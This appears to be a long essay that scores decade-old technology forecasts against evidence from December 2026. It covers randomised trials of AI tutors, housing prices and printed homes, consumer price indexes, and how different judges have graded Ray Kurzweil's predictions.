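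Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected online courses to replace most universities. His start-up Udacity offered free university-level classes online, and some carried college credit for $150, according to MIT Technology Review's *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning* (2013). In a 2012 Wired interview quoted by Hack Education (2013), Thrun imagined that job applicants would tout Udacity degrees within 10 years. He also imagined that within 50 years only 10 institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity might be one of them.

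Diamandis's XPRIZE Foundation tried to bring such a future about with the Global Learning XPRIZE, a $15 million competition announced in 2014 and funded by Musk. Teams had to write tablet software that children with little or no schooling could use to teach themselves basic reading, writing and arithmetic in 15 months.

### Knewton, Udacity and the XPRIZE field test

Ferreira left Knewton at the end of 2016, and the publisher Wiley bought the business in May 2019. That month, Ravitch (2019), an education historian, welcomed Knewton's failure as a defeat for software that recorded students' every keystroke. Years earlier, in e-Literate's *Yes, I did say that Knewton is “selling snake oil”*, an education technology analyst had accused Ferreira of overselling the product. Knewton's software could pick the next exercise, but it could not discuss why an answer was wrong, which is much of what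 a human tutor does.

Udacity's founder, Sebastian Thrun, told Fast Company in November 2013 that the company had "a lousy product", after pass rates were low in its first for-credit courses at San José State University. Udacity turned to job training, and the consulting firm Accenture bought it in 2024.

The XPRIZE produced a more encouraging result. Five finalists tested their software with nearly 3,000 children in about 170 Tanzanian villages, on tablets that Google donated. Two of the teams, Kitkit School and onebillion, split the $10 million grand prize in 2019. About three-quarters of the children had reportedly never attended school, and more than 90% could not read a single word of Swahili. After 15 months that share had fallen to nearly half. Some of the children would probably have learned to read a few words anyway, so the drop overstates the software's effect. But few other programmes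 reach children in places with no school.

### Bloom's two sigmas

People who forecast AI tutors often rely on a 1984 article by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations, or sigmas, higher than pupils in an ordinary class. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Bloom called this gap the "two sigma problem" because no school system could afford a tutor for every child. A machine that tutored as well as a person would solve the problem.

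A trial's *effect size* is its gain divided by the standard deviation, and it can be converted into a change of rank. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. An effect size of 0.3 lifts a pupil in the middle of the group by 0.3 × 10 = 3 marks, to 63. About 62% of the pupils without a tutor scored below that, so the pupil moves from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Bloom's effect size of 2 would lift the same pupil to 80 marks, above about 98% of them. In general, an effect size of *d* lifts the middle pupil above a share Φ(*d*) of the pupils without a tutor, where Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *d*.

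Researchers have since found much smaller gains from human tutoring. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average across randomised studies at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Bloom's figure came from two doctoral projects in which tutors taught new topics for a few weeks and pupils were tested on exactly what the tutors had covered. The tutors also made pupils correct their mistakes until they reached a high mark, so the gain reflects that requirement as well as the personal attention.

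Older tutoring software mostly did worse than human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low give a range of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations for mathematics programs, with larger gains where ordinary teaching was weak. In India, an after-school programme that used adaptive software raised mathematics scores by 0.37 in four and a half months. An AI that matched human tutors should produce an effect of about 0.3, so even a successful one would fall far short of 2.

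### Practice scores and exam scores

A chatbot can raise a pupil's marks by doing the work, so a trial needs a test that pupils take without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and another with a version that gave hints instead of answers. A third had only textbooks and notes.

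Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only textbooks, and pupils with the hint-giving version did 127% better. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The hint-giving version mostly removed this harm, but its users only matched the textbook group on the exam, KQED reported, so their higher practice scores did not lead to measurable extra learning.

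How students use an unrestricted chatbot also seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Students with AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. The students chose how to use it, so this difference may partly reflect differences between the students themselves.

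By October 2025, the repository run by Stanford University's SCALE Initiative held over 800 papers on AI in schools, of which only 20 were strong studies of cause and effect, according to its review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. The review found that pupils often did better while they had an AI tool, but the gains could shrink or vanish when they lost it.

Some newer tutors do better because they make pupils work through their errors. In a 2026 trial of a mathematics tutor called Numi, pupils who practised without AI could see a worked solution after a mistake, but could easily skim it. Numi took the other pupils through the problem step by step, and Numi's researchers think this is why those pupils learned more, according to FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University.

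### AI tutors against human teachers

The closest test of Diamandis's capability claim took place in a Harvard physics course. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor that students used at home with a class in which they solved problems in groups, a method that usually beats lecturing. The 194 students had one lesson of each kind, one on surface tension and the other on fluid flow, and took a test straight after each. The median score rose from 2.75 to 4.5 after the AI lesson and to 3.5 after the class. The effect size was at least 0.63, and the typical student spent 49 minutes with the AI against 60 in class.

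The AI lessons produced a strong result compared with good teaching, but the trial covered only one lesson per student and did not test what students remembered a month later. The researchers collected 142 test scores after AI lessons and 174 after classes. If the less motivated students were the ones who skipped the AI lesson, the comparison makes it look better than it was. The researchers had written the lessons and given GPT-4 full solutions, because they did not trust it to solve the problems correctly unaided. Today's models are far stronger, so that help matters less.

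*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that compared AI with human tutors among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The pupils used Eedi, a mathematics website that offered either a prewritten hint or a text chat when they got a question wrong. In some chats a human tutor wrote the replies, and in others Google's LearnLM model drafted them and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. The tutors sent 76% of the drafts with almost no change, and a later review found five factual errors in 3,617 messages.

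Pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a human alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and the human tutors has an uncertainty range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better for LearnLM. In this trial, AI supervised by a human probably taught at least as well as human tutors alone. The supervising tutors most often stepped in to speed things up, because LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience.

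AI can also coach human tutors. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomly gave about half of 783 online tutors a tool that suggested what to say next when a pupil made a mistake. The 783 tutors taught about 1,000 American pupils, mostly from poor families. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson 66% of the time if their tutor had the tool and 62% if not. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the rates were 65% and 56%. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. The trial found no significant gain on year-end tests, though pupils switched tutors so often that it could hardly have detected one. The researchers estimated that a full year with the tool might add 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

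### Longer trials

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial of an AI tutor in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. A lottery assigned places among first-year senior secondary pupils who had volunteered at nine public schools. Pupils given places attended twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers kept them on task. The other volunteers got nothing extra. Pupils given places scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a final test that included questions about AI. They scored 0.23 higher in English, the main subject, and 0.21 higher on the schools' own end-of-year English exam.

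Because the other pupils stayed in their usual lessons, the gain reflects both the chatbot and up to 18 hours of supervised study. Comparing the chatbot sessions with a human-led English club would have separated the two. Also, 36% of the winners and 50% of the losers missed the final test. The researchers corrected for this and still found a gain, but leaving out the largest school halves the main estimate to 0.16.

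The World Bank team equated the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure popular with newspapers. The conversion divides the effect by what pupils normally learn in a year, and it implies that Nigerian pupils normally gain only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The figure therefore depends as much on how little pupils normally learn in school as on the tutor's effect. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) makes the same criticism of a Google DeepMind trial in Sierra Leone, where a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics became 1.2 to 1.7 years.

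The World Bank team also predicted that a full school year would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, the upper end of which would match Bloom's two sigmas. The prediction assumes that each extra session helps as much as the last, and nobody has observed a tutoring programme sustaining that for a year.

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) report a trial in England of Medly, a tutor for the science exams that pupils take at 16. The comparison group revised the same topics for the same 30 minutes a week using whatever else they liked, including other software in some classes. After four weeks, Medly's users scored 14.0 out of 35 on average and the comparison group 11.4, an effect size of 0.33. The comparison is fairer than the one in the Nigerian study, but 31% of the pupils did not take the final test, and its questions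 closely matched what Medly taught.

The largest trial so far, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), involved 7,200 students. Professors of statistics, data analysis and similar subjects designed their own AI tools, including tutors that asked questions, practice exams and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32, though the uncertainty ranges from nearly zero to about 0.6. In a survey, students most often praised the practice and exam preparation. The professors were still teaching the courses, so the trial provides little evidence about replacing them with AI.

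### Why gains shrink in ordinary schools

Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest school trial, which covered two years and 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The researchers randomly picked grades in which pupils who were behind in mathematics would use the Khan Academy website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial sessions. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. The gain was small:

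| Trial | Length | What the comparison group did | Effect size | Average pupil moves from 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | Active class | 0.63 | 74th |
| Harrison and colleagues | Four weeks | Own revision | 0.33 | 63rd |
| De Simone and colleagues, English | Six weeks | Nothing extra | 0.23 | 59th |
| Li and colleagues | A term | Same course without the tools | 0.26–0.32 | 60th–63rd |
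| Oreopoulos and Low | Two school years | Usual remedial lessons | 0.06–0.08 a year | 52nd–53rd |

Some of the fall is due to differences between the tests, because a test written around the lesson will show a bigger effect than a general one. Low use probably explains more of it. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. When pupils made a mistake in an exercise, they asked it for help only 17% of the time. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

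The gains were about as large as those from Khan Academy without AI, so the extra practice may explain all of them. An optional tutor would probably do worse, because these sessions were mandatory and a teacher was present.

Younger children used their tutor even less. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools and after-school programmes, with about 350 pupils in total. Among children who had the tutor to themselves, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used it, although they had scheduled time for it. Average use was 2 minutes a week in the first district and 5 in the second, compared with the 30 the maker recommended. Giving small groups a person to encourage them added 1 and 4 minutes a week respectively, and reading scores did not improve.

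Impressive results from educational software often come from the small minority of pupils who use a program heavily, and who are usually keen and already doing well. Researchers call this the "5 percent problem". Khan Academy's leaders have admitted that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, who did not know what to ask it. In 2026 they redesigned it to offer help during practice without being asked.

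A chatbot can explain long division at any hour, but a twelve-year-old who does not want to learn it will not ask. University students may be the exception because they have a graded exam to pass and a professor who has built the tool into the course.

### Rich and poor pupils

Diamandis promised that rich and poor children would have the same teacher. A free chatbot comes close to that for any family with a phone and an internet connection, but the trials suggest that pupils who already have advantages often gain more from it. In Nigeria, the gains were larger for pupils from better-off homes and for those with higher earlier marks. The researchers heard that many poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. The strongest pupils also gained most in Sierra Leone, according to The Context. In the American reading trials, the children who used the tutor tended to be the better readers.

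Medly is a partial counterexample. Its effect was 0.28 for pupils poor enough to qualify for free school meals and 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tutor CoPilot helped pupils with the weakest tutors the most. Both trials supplied the tool through a school programme, which may matter more for equality than the tool's price.

Poorer pupils in Nigeria still learned more than they would have without the programme, so the gap between richer and poorer pupils can widen even when everyone gains. But rich families can buy the same chatbot and also pay someone to make sure their child uses it.

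### The cost of schooling

Khanmigo cost the Tennessee schools about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and adds 0.3 standard deviations, and the Khan Academy programme adds 0.07, the gain per dollar is:

(0.07 / $15) / (0.3 / $3,000) ≈ 47

The software is nearly 50 times better value on these figures, but they leave out the salary of the teacher who ran the session, which the school was already paying. A pupil who needs to catch up by 0.3 also cannot do so with a programme that delivers 0.07.

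Education Week (2026) reported that American school districts with uncertain funding might turn to AI tutoring to save money. *Research on AI Tutoring*, a summary for school leaders by Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, recommends AI that supports human tutors, because there is not yet enough evidence for AI tutors that work directly with pupils.

So far the savings have not reached taxpayers. American public schools spent about $11,800 per pupil in the 2016 school year and about $16,500 in 2023, a 40% increase while prices rose about 27%. Most of the money pays staff. College students still pay tuition. Schools also look after children while their parents work and make them sit down to study, and no trial has tested software as a replacement for that.

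### Verdicts

| Forecast | Due | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis: an AI teaches as well as the best professors | July 2036 | Partly met | Beat a good physics class over single lessons, untested over a whole course |
| Diamandis: pupils of every income learn from one | July 2036 | Partly met | Easy to get, little used as a tutor in ordinary schools |
| Diamandis: lessons are effectively free | July 2036 | Partly met | Free or about $15 a year, but schools cost more than in 2016 |
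| Ferreira: software that knows a student's strengths "down to the percentile" | 2015 | Missed | Unproven when Wiley bought Knewton |
| Thrun: job applicants tout Udacity degrees | 2022 | Partly met | Short certificates, not degrees |
| Thrun: ten institutions deliver all higher education | 2062 | Not yet due | Many thousands remain |

The XPRIZE set a target and made no prediction, so it has no row in the table. Ferreira's claim, like the one about cancer diagnosis, was about the present day when he made it, so later progress cannot make it correct. Chatbots now do much of what he described, seven years after Knewton's sale. In Time's *A Is For Adaptive*, he also forecast that "everybody is going to produce adaptive applications one day", which cannot be scored because it has no deadline.

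Diamandis's capability claim is the most likely of the three to be fully met by 2036, since the models improve every few months and the Harvard tutor ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Proving it would require a trial in which excellent teachers and an AI each taught a whole course, and their students took the same exam at the end and another some months later. The deployment claim depends on whether pupils are willing to use the tutor, and a better model may not make them more willing. Khan Academy redesigned its tutor to speak first in a direct attempt to get pupils to use it, but the school rollout began only after the Tennessee trial had ended.

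## Housing costs, scored by price statistics

Housing is a demanding test of demonetization because no machine can make more land in Manhattan, whereas software can copy a lesson for almost nothing. Housing is also the largest item in household budgets, with about 44% of the weight in the American consumer price index once utilities and furnishings are included. Official statistics on it go back decades.

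### The argument in 2016

Diamandis noted that an apartment in Manhattan costs many times as much as a similar one in a small town because it is close to well-paid jobs and entertainment. He argued that technology would make that closeness matter less. Self-driving cars would make long commutes bearable, and virtual reality would let other people work from home, meeting their colleagues as avatars in a virtual office. People could then move to cheaper land, where robots and 3D printers would build their homes for less.

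The geometry of the commuting argument is sound. Someone who averages 30 miles an hour in a straight line and accepts a half-hour commute can live anywhere within 15 miles of work, an area of about 700 square miles. If a self-driving car makes a full hour acceptable, the radius doubles and the area quadruples to about 2,800 square miles. The same households would compete for four times as much land, so the average plot should get cheaper. Railways and motorways opened up suburbs in a similar way.

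The building argument relied on early demonstrations. In 2014 the Shanghai company WinSun announced that it had printed ten small houses in 24 hours for less than $5,000 each. A construction printer has a nozzle on a moving frame that squeezes out strips of quick-setting concrete mix, building the walls layer by layer.

Readers discussed the essay in a Straight Dope message board thread, *Cost of Living Is Poised to Plummet in the Next 20 Years*. One poster listed costs that a printer does not affect, including land, appliances, architects, permits and taxes. After reading about the ten printed houses, the same poster concluded that the printer had made only the structure, and that people still had to add insulation, pipes, wiring, heating and finishes. Another pointed out that English factories already sold mobile homes for about £6,000, and that these had not made housing cheap.

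The posters disagreed about why cities are expensive. Some thought cheap places are cheap because they lack restaurants, museums, friends or good weather, which working from home would not change. Later in the thread, another poster replied that most people live in big cities because the work is there, and would leave if they could. Nobody could settle this in 2016, but the pandemic later provided a test.

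### Prices since 2016

So far, American homes have become more expensive. The Case-Shiller national index, which compares successive sale prices of the same houses, was about 80% higher in September 2026 than in September 2016. Consumer prices as a whole rose 40% over the same period, so homes became roughly 30% more expensive after inflation. A separate index from the Federal Housing Finance Agency has been higher than a year earlier in every quarter since the start of 2012, according to the agency's *U.S. House Prices Rise 2.1 Percent Year over Year* (2026).

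The Case-Shiller index of US house prices rose 2.1% in the year to September 2026 while consumer prices rose 3.7%, the sixteenth month in a row of decline in real terms (McBride 2026, *Case-Shiller*). Prices rose 6.9% in Chicago and fell 1.9% in Seattle. High borrowing costs are the most likely cause of the slowdown. Mortgage rates were above 7% (Once 2026, *US house prices rise 2.5% as higher mortgage rates cool demand*), about twice their level in autumn 2016.

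Rents rose 50% between October 2016 and October 2026, or about 8% after inflation. They matter more than sale prices to the third of American households that rent, and they are less sensitive to interest rates.

Incomes grew too, but more slowly than house prices. The median existing home sold for about $234,000 in 2016, 4.0 times the median household income of $59,000. In 2024 it sold for about $407,500, or 4.9 times an income of $83,700. Mortgage payments rose much faster than prices because interest rates roughly doubled. With a 20% deposit, the monthly payment on the median home was about $840 in autumn 2016, when rates were around 3.5%, and about $2,200 in 2025, at 7%.

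Real house prices can fall for reasons other than technology, so a fall alone doesn't show that Diamandis's forecast is coming true. British house prices rose by about a quarter between autumn 2016 and autumn 2025, while consumer prices rose by more than a third. Homes there became cheaper in real terms even though Britain had almost no driverless taxis or printed houses. In China, existing homes lost roughly a fifth of their value between 2021 and 2025, according to official figures, after the government restricted lending to property developers and several of them collapsed.

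### Remote work without headsets

Diamandis was right that many people would stop travelling to an office every day, but the pandemic caused the change, and people used video calls to do it. Americans worked from home on about 7% of their paid working days in 2019 and about a quarter since 2023, according to surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. Headsets played almost no part. Meta, which owns Facebook, launched a virtual meeting room for headset users in 2021 and closed it in February 2026.

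Remote work suddenly made distance from work matter less for millions of people, as the forecast required, but housing became more expensive. In *Housing Demand and Remote Work* (2022), John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland compared American metropolitan areas where many people could work from home with areas where few could. Each extra percentage point of remote work raised house prices by about 0.9%. They estimated that the shift to remote work had raised national prices by about 15% by late 2021, more than half of the total rise of 24% since late 2019.

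The likely reason is that people who work at home want more space. They look for a spare room or leave a shared flat for somewhere quieter, and builders can't add rooms as fast as demand for them grows. The national estimate is less certain than those for individual cities, because it is extrapolated from differences between places and because mortgage rates were also unusually low. It also covers only two years, and demand for space should raise prices less once builders have had time to respond.

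Home prices did shift between places in the direction Diamandis expected. Arpit Gupta and colleagues found that during the pandemic, home prices and rents fell in the centres of most American metropolitan areas and rose farther out. Offices lost even more value. Gupta, Vrinda Mittal and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that remote work would reduce the long-run value of New York's office buildings by roughly two-fifths.

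But few people moved as far as the forecast required. Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom found that households and businesses moved from the centres of large cities to the surrounding suburbs, a pattern they called the "donut effect". They found much less movement from large cities to small ones. Most remote workers had to be in the office two or three days a week, so they could live farther out but not leave the region. The message-board posters who blamed jobs for the price of city housing were partly right, since people did leave the centre when their employers allowed it.

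When distance matters less, land loses value in the centre and gains it farther out. A household that sells in the centre and buys in the suburbs may save money, while one that already rents in the suburbs pays more. Total housing costs fall only if builders put many more homes on the newly attractive land. Self-driving cars might lower costs more than video calls do, because a passenger who naps on the way to work doesn't need a home office. This can't be tested until ordinary commuters can afford robotaxis that use freeways.

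### Printed and factory-built homes

ICON, a Texas company founded in 2017, is the best-known American maker of construction printers. In March 2018 it showed a small house in Austin that had cost about $10,000 to print, and it planned to cut the cost to $4,000. It gave no deadline, so the plan cannot count as a forecast. ICON later printed the walls of 100 houses north of Austin for Lennar, one of the country's largest homebuilders. They went on sale at roughly $450,000 to $600,000, similar to the prices of other new houses in the area. American builders complete about 1.5 million homes a year, so these 100 houses are less than 0.01% of a year's output.

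ICON still attracts investors, and raised $200 million to manufacture a new printer called Titan and open a research centre (Thibault, 2026, *3D-printing giant Icon raises $200M*). It has also set up a division for military, intelligence and space projects. Armies may be better customers than families, since they need buildings in remote places where labour is scarce. Building Design+Construction's *First of 10 3D-printed barracks opens at Fort Bliss* (2026) calls the Texas barracks the American military's largest robotic construction project so far.

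Elsewhere, printed homes are still novelties. Sacramento got its first officially permitted one, printed in 12 days, in July 2026 (Quirke, 2026, *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent*). Los Angeles County got its first two months later, Quirke reported, twelve years after WinSun's announcement. In Maine, university researchers were still testing the idea in December (Miller, 2026, *Maine researchers test 3D-printed homes as a potential answer to housing shortage*).

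A Danish project better shows how printing affects a whole building schedule. ArchDaily's *3D Printed Homes* describes 36 student apartments in Holstebro that a contractor finished in 12 months by combining printed structural parts with conventional methods. The printer may have saved some weeks on the walls, but a year is normal for a single-storey development of that size.

Factories offered another way to save labour. Katerra, founded in California in 2015, raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank. It planned to design apartment buildings, make the parts in its own factories and assemble them with its own crews. It went bankrupt in June 2021 after cost overruns and delays. Better machines would not have removed a basic difficulty of the business, which is that a factory owner must keep paying for the factory when demand drops, while a conventional builder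 can stop hiring subcontractors.

Some factory-built homes are cheap. Manufactured homes, the modern successors of the mobile home, cost roughly half as much per square foot as houses built on site, excluding land, and American factories ship about 100,000 of them a year. Towns often forbid them or confine them to particular areas, and buyers frequently pay higher interest because lenders treat the home as a vehicle. These homes were on sale long before 2016, so the market did not lack the technology.

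### Fewer homes per worker

Construction has a poor record of turning new tools into lower costs. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per American construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the whole economy roughly doubled. A bad price index could make productivity appear to fall, so they also counted houses and square feet built per worker, and found no growth in those measures either.

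In 2024, Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues examined an earlier period of construction productivity. American builders became much more productive between 1940 and 1970, when firms put up thousands of similar houses at a time, so the industry is capable of progress. The economists blame the later slowdown on land-use rules that tightened after 1970 and made large projects hard to approve. Small projects suit small firms, and the biggest homebuilders complete several times as many homes per employee as the smallest.

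If this explanation is right, house printers face the same problem. A printer is expensive to buy, move and set up, so it pays for itself only when a crew can print one house after another on the same site. An owner who wins approval for three houses at a time gains little from a printer. The evidence for this explanation rests mostly on timing and comparisons between places, so other causes, such as stricter safety rules and more complicated houses, may also have contributed.

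### The price of the land

A buyer pays for a structure and for the land under it, and a construction robot can reduce only the cost of the structure. Suppose the structure makes up 60% of a home's price, the walls make up 20% of the structure's cost, and printing halves the cost of the walls. The saving is:

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6% of the price

If construction makes up 60% of a new home's price and the frame makes up 20% of construction costs, halving the cost of the frame lowers the price by 6%. On a $400,000 home, that saves $24,000, which is worth having but much less than the headline "half-price walls" suggests. Even if the frame were free, the price would fall by only 12%. If robots halved the cost of everything in the structure, including the plumbing, wiring and kitchen, it would fall by 30%. These assumed shares are close to those in a 2024 survey by the National Association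 of Home Builders, which found that construction made up about 64% of the price of a new house and the frame about 17% of construction costs.

The saving is even smaller in expensive cities, where buyers need the most help. When land accounts for three-quarters of a home's price, halving the cost of the walls lowers the price by 2.5%.

The buyer may not receive even that much. In a town that allows only a fixed number of new homes, the price depends on what buyers will pay to live there. If building gets $24,000 cheaper, developers can offer $24,000 more for each plot, and competition between them will pass much of the saving to landowners. On the edge of a city with plenty of open land and few restrictions, competition between builders should pass most of the saving to buyers.

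Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012 and attributed about 80% of the rise in real house prices since the Second World War to land. That is the best argument for Diamandis's commuting idea, because a technology that made far more land usable would address the larger cause of the rise. It also suggests that his building idea could not have done much alone.

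In Austin, where ICON is based, developers used ordinary methods to build apartments at an exceptional rate after 2020, and asking rents then fell by roughly a fifth from their peak. Those apartments did more for tenants than 3D-printed homes have.

### Verdicts on housing

| Forecast | Due | Verdict | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamandis: people no longer need to live near work | July 2036 | Partly met | About a quarter of paid days at home, thanks to video calls |
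| Diamandis: machines build homes with far less labour | July 2036 | Not yet due | Printers make walls, as they did in 2014 |
| Diamandis: builders adopt the machines widely | July 2036 | Not yet due | Far below 1% of new homes |
| Diamandis: households pay much less for a home | July 2036 | Not yet due | Up about 30% to buy and 8% to rent, after inflation |

The "partly met" rating is generous, because he expected headsets and self-driving cars to bring about the change. If his horizon had been one decade, the price claim would be wrong, with prices moving in the opposite direction from his forecast.

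### Seven prices, ten years on

Diamandis's essay argued that transport, food, healthcare, housing, energy, education and entertainment would all become much cheaper. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a price index close to each category. The figures below compare the indexes for October 2016 and October 2026, from the Bureau's *Consumer Price Index* (2016) and *Consumer Price Index* (2026). To adjust for inflation, the ratio of each index's 2026 value to its 2016 value is divided by the ratio for all items, 1.396. For example, the medical care index rose from 469.2 to 595.5, a ratio of 1.269, and 1.269 / 1.396 is 0.909, a real fall of 9%.

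| Category | Change in price | Change after general inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | +51% | +8% |
| Food | +42% | +2% |
| Healthcare | +27% | −9% |
| Housing | +47% | +5% |
| Energy | +75% | +25% |
| Education | +30% | −7% |
| Entertainment | +26% | −10% |
| All items | +40% | 0% |

Every category costs more in dollars. Prices for healthcare, education and entertainment rose more slowly than prices in general, but none fell by more than about a tenth after inflation.

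The last column shows only which categories became cheaper relative to the others. The six categories other than energy, which the index also counts under housing and transport, make up about 91% of the consumer basket, so their prices can't all fall far relative to general inflation. The title of Diamandis's essay described the cost of living as "poised to plummet", and a comparison with wages is needed to show whether living became cheaper overall. Average hourly pay in the private sector rose about 42% between September 2016 and September 2025, while prices rose about 35%, so the cost of living measured in working time fell by roughly 5%.

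A price index also doesn't show why a price moved. Doctors' fees rose 16% in the decade, while hospital prices rose 52%. Medicare has reduced its basic payment rate for doctors since 2016, and many private insurers use Medicare's fees as a guide, so the smaller rise in doctors' fees may not be due to AI diagnosis. The slow growth in college tuition, which makes up about half of the education index, is probably due more to falling enrolment and universities' fee freezes during the pandemic than to online lessons.

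The choice of month can affect a price comparison as much as the technology does. Gasoline was 93% more expensive in October 2026 than in October 2016, or 38% after inflation. A year earlier, it had been only about 4% more expensive after inflation. The energy row therefore mostly reflects a recent jump in fuel prices and is weak evidence about the solar power Diamandis was counting on. Electricity alone rose 7% after inflation.

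The index leaves out some gains. A free chatbot lesson or an evening of free online video has no price, so a family that swaps a paid tutor for the chatbot spends less without changing the tuition index. The index also leaves out most of what governments and employers pay on a household's behalf, including the cost of public schools. Leaving out free services probably matters most for entertainment, where a measured fall of 10% may understate how much cheaper an evening at home has become.

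A very large fall in a price that most households pay would still be hard to miss in price statistics. The communication index, which covers phones, computers, postage and internet service, fell 6% in dollars over the decade and about 33% after inflation. Part of that fall comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics counting a faster computer at the same price as a price cut. But cameras, encyclopedias and phone calls, the usual examples of demonetization, belong to the same part of the economy. If self-driving cars had cut most Americans' transport costs to a fifth, the transport row would show a large fall.

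## The track records of technology forecasters

The verdicts so far cover a few dozen forecasts in five fields, too few to show how well people forecast technology in general. Other judges have scored hundreds of forecasts at once. Their scores for one famous forecaster range from 3% to 86% correct, mostly because they disagree about what counts as a correct forecast.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

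Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, argues that technological progress keeps accelerating. He and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which sold courses on exponentially advancing technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil claims to be right 86% of the time, and Diamandis has repeated the figure. Diamandis counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%.

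Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to rate the predictions Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999 for 2009 and 2019 as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, which covers the 2009 predictions, Armstrong called him "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Armstrong reasoned that the predictions were not yes-or-no questions, so getting even 30% right would be far better than guessing. But only eight people took part. Armstrong rated all 172 predictions, and just one other person rated more than half.

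In Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), a much larger panel of 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings to 105 predictions. About 12% of the ratings were "true", and more than half were "false".

The software engineer Dan Luu argued in *Futurist predictions* (2022) that even 12% was too generous, because adding up ratings does not show how many predictions came true. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found only three of the 105 whose average was closest to "true". But averaging makes it hard for a prediction to be classed as either true or false. If 25 volunteers call a prediction true and five call it weakly false, the average is already too far from "true" to count. The same method puts only 32 predictions, or 30%, closest to "false".

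Luu also objected that volunteers could skip predictions, which would distort the totals. This is a serious problem for the 2009 ratings, but in the 2019 round only four volunteers skipped any, and Armstrong found that excluding them did not change the results to two significant figures.

Luu then independently scored Kurzweil's predictions, using the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had relied on. A prediction counted as correct only if it came true as written and by its date, and four of 59 met that standard. The successes were mostly modest, such as the prediction that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019.

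| Judge | Kurzweil predictions | What counted as a hit | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil and Diamandis | 147 | Correct, or a year or two out | 86% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | A rating of "true" | 12% of ratings |
| Luu, using the volunteers' ratings | The same 105 | An average closest to "true" | 3% |
| Luu | 59 | True as written | 7% |

### Two readings of the futurists

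Kurzweil was one of several people Luu scored from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Using an existing list kept Luu from picking only the failures. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business author Patrick Dixon got 10% right. Others, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

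For contrast, Luu added some forecasters he remembered as accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Because Luu chose them for their success, their records don't show how common good forecasters are.

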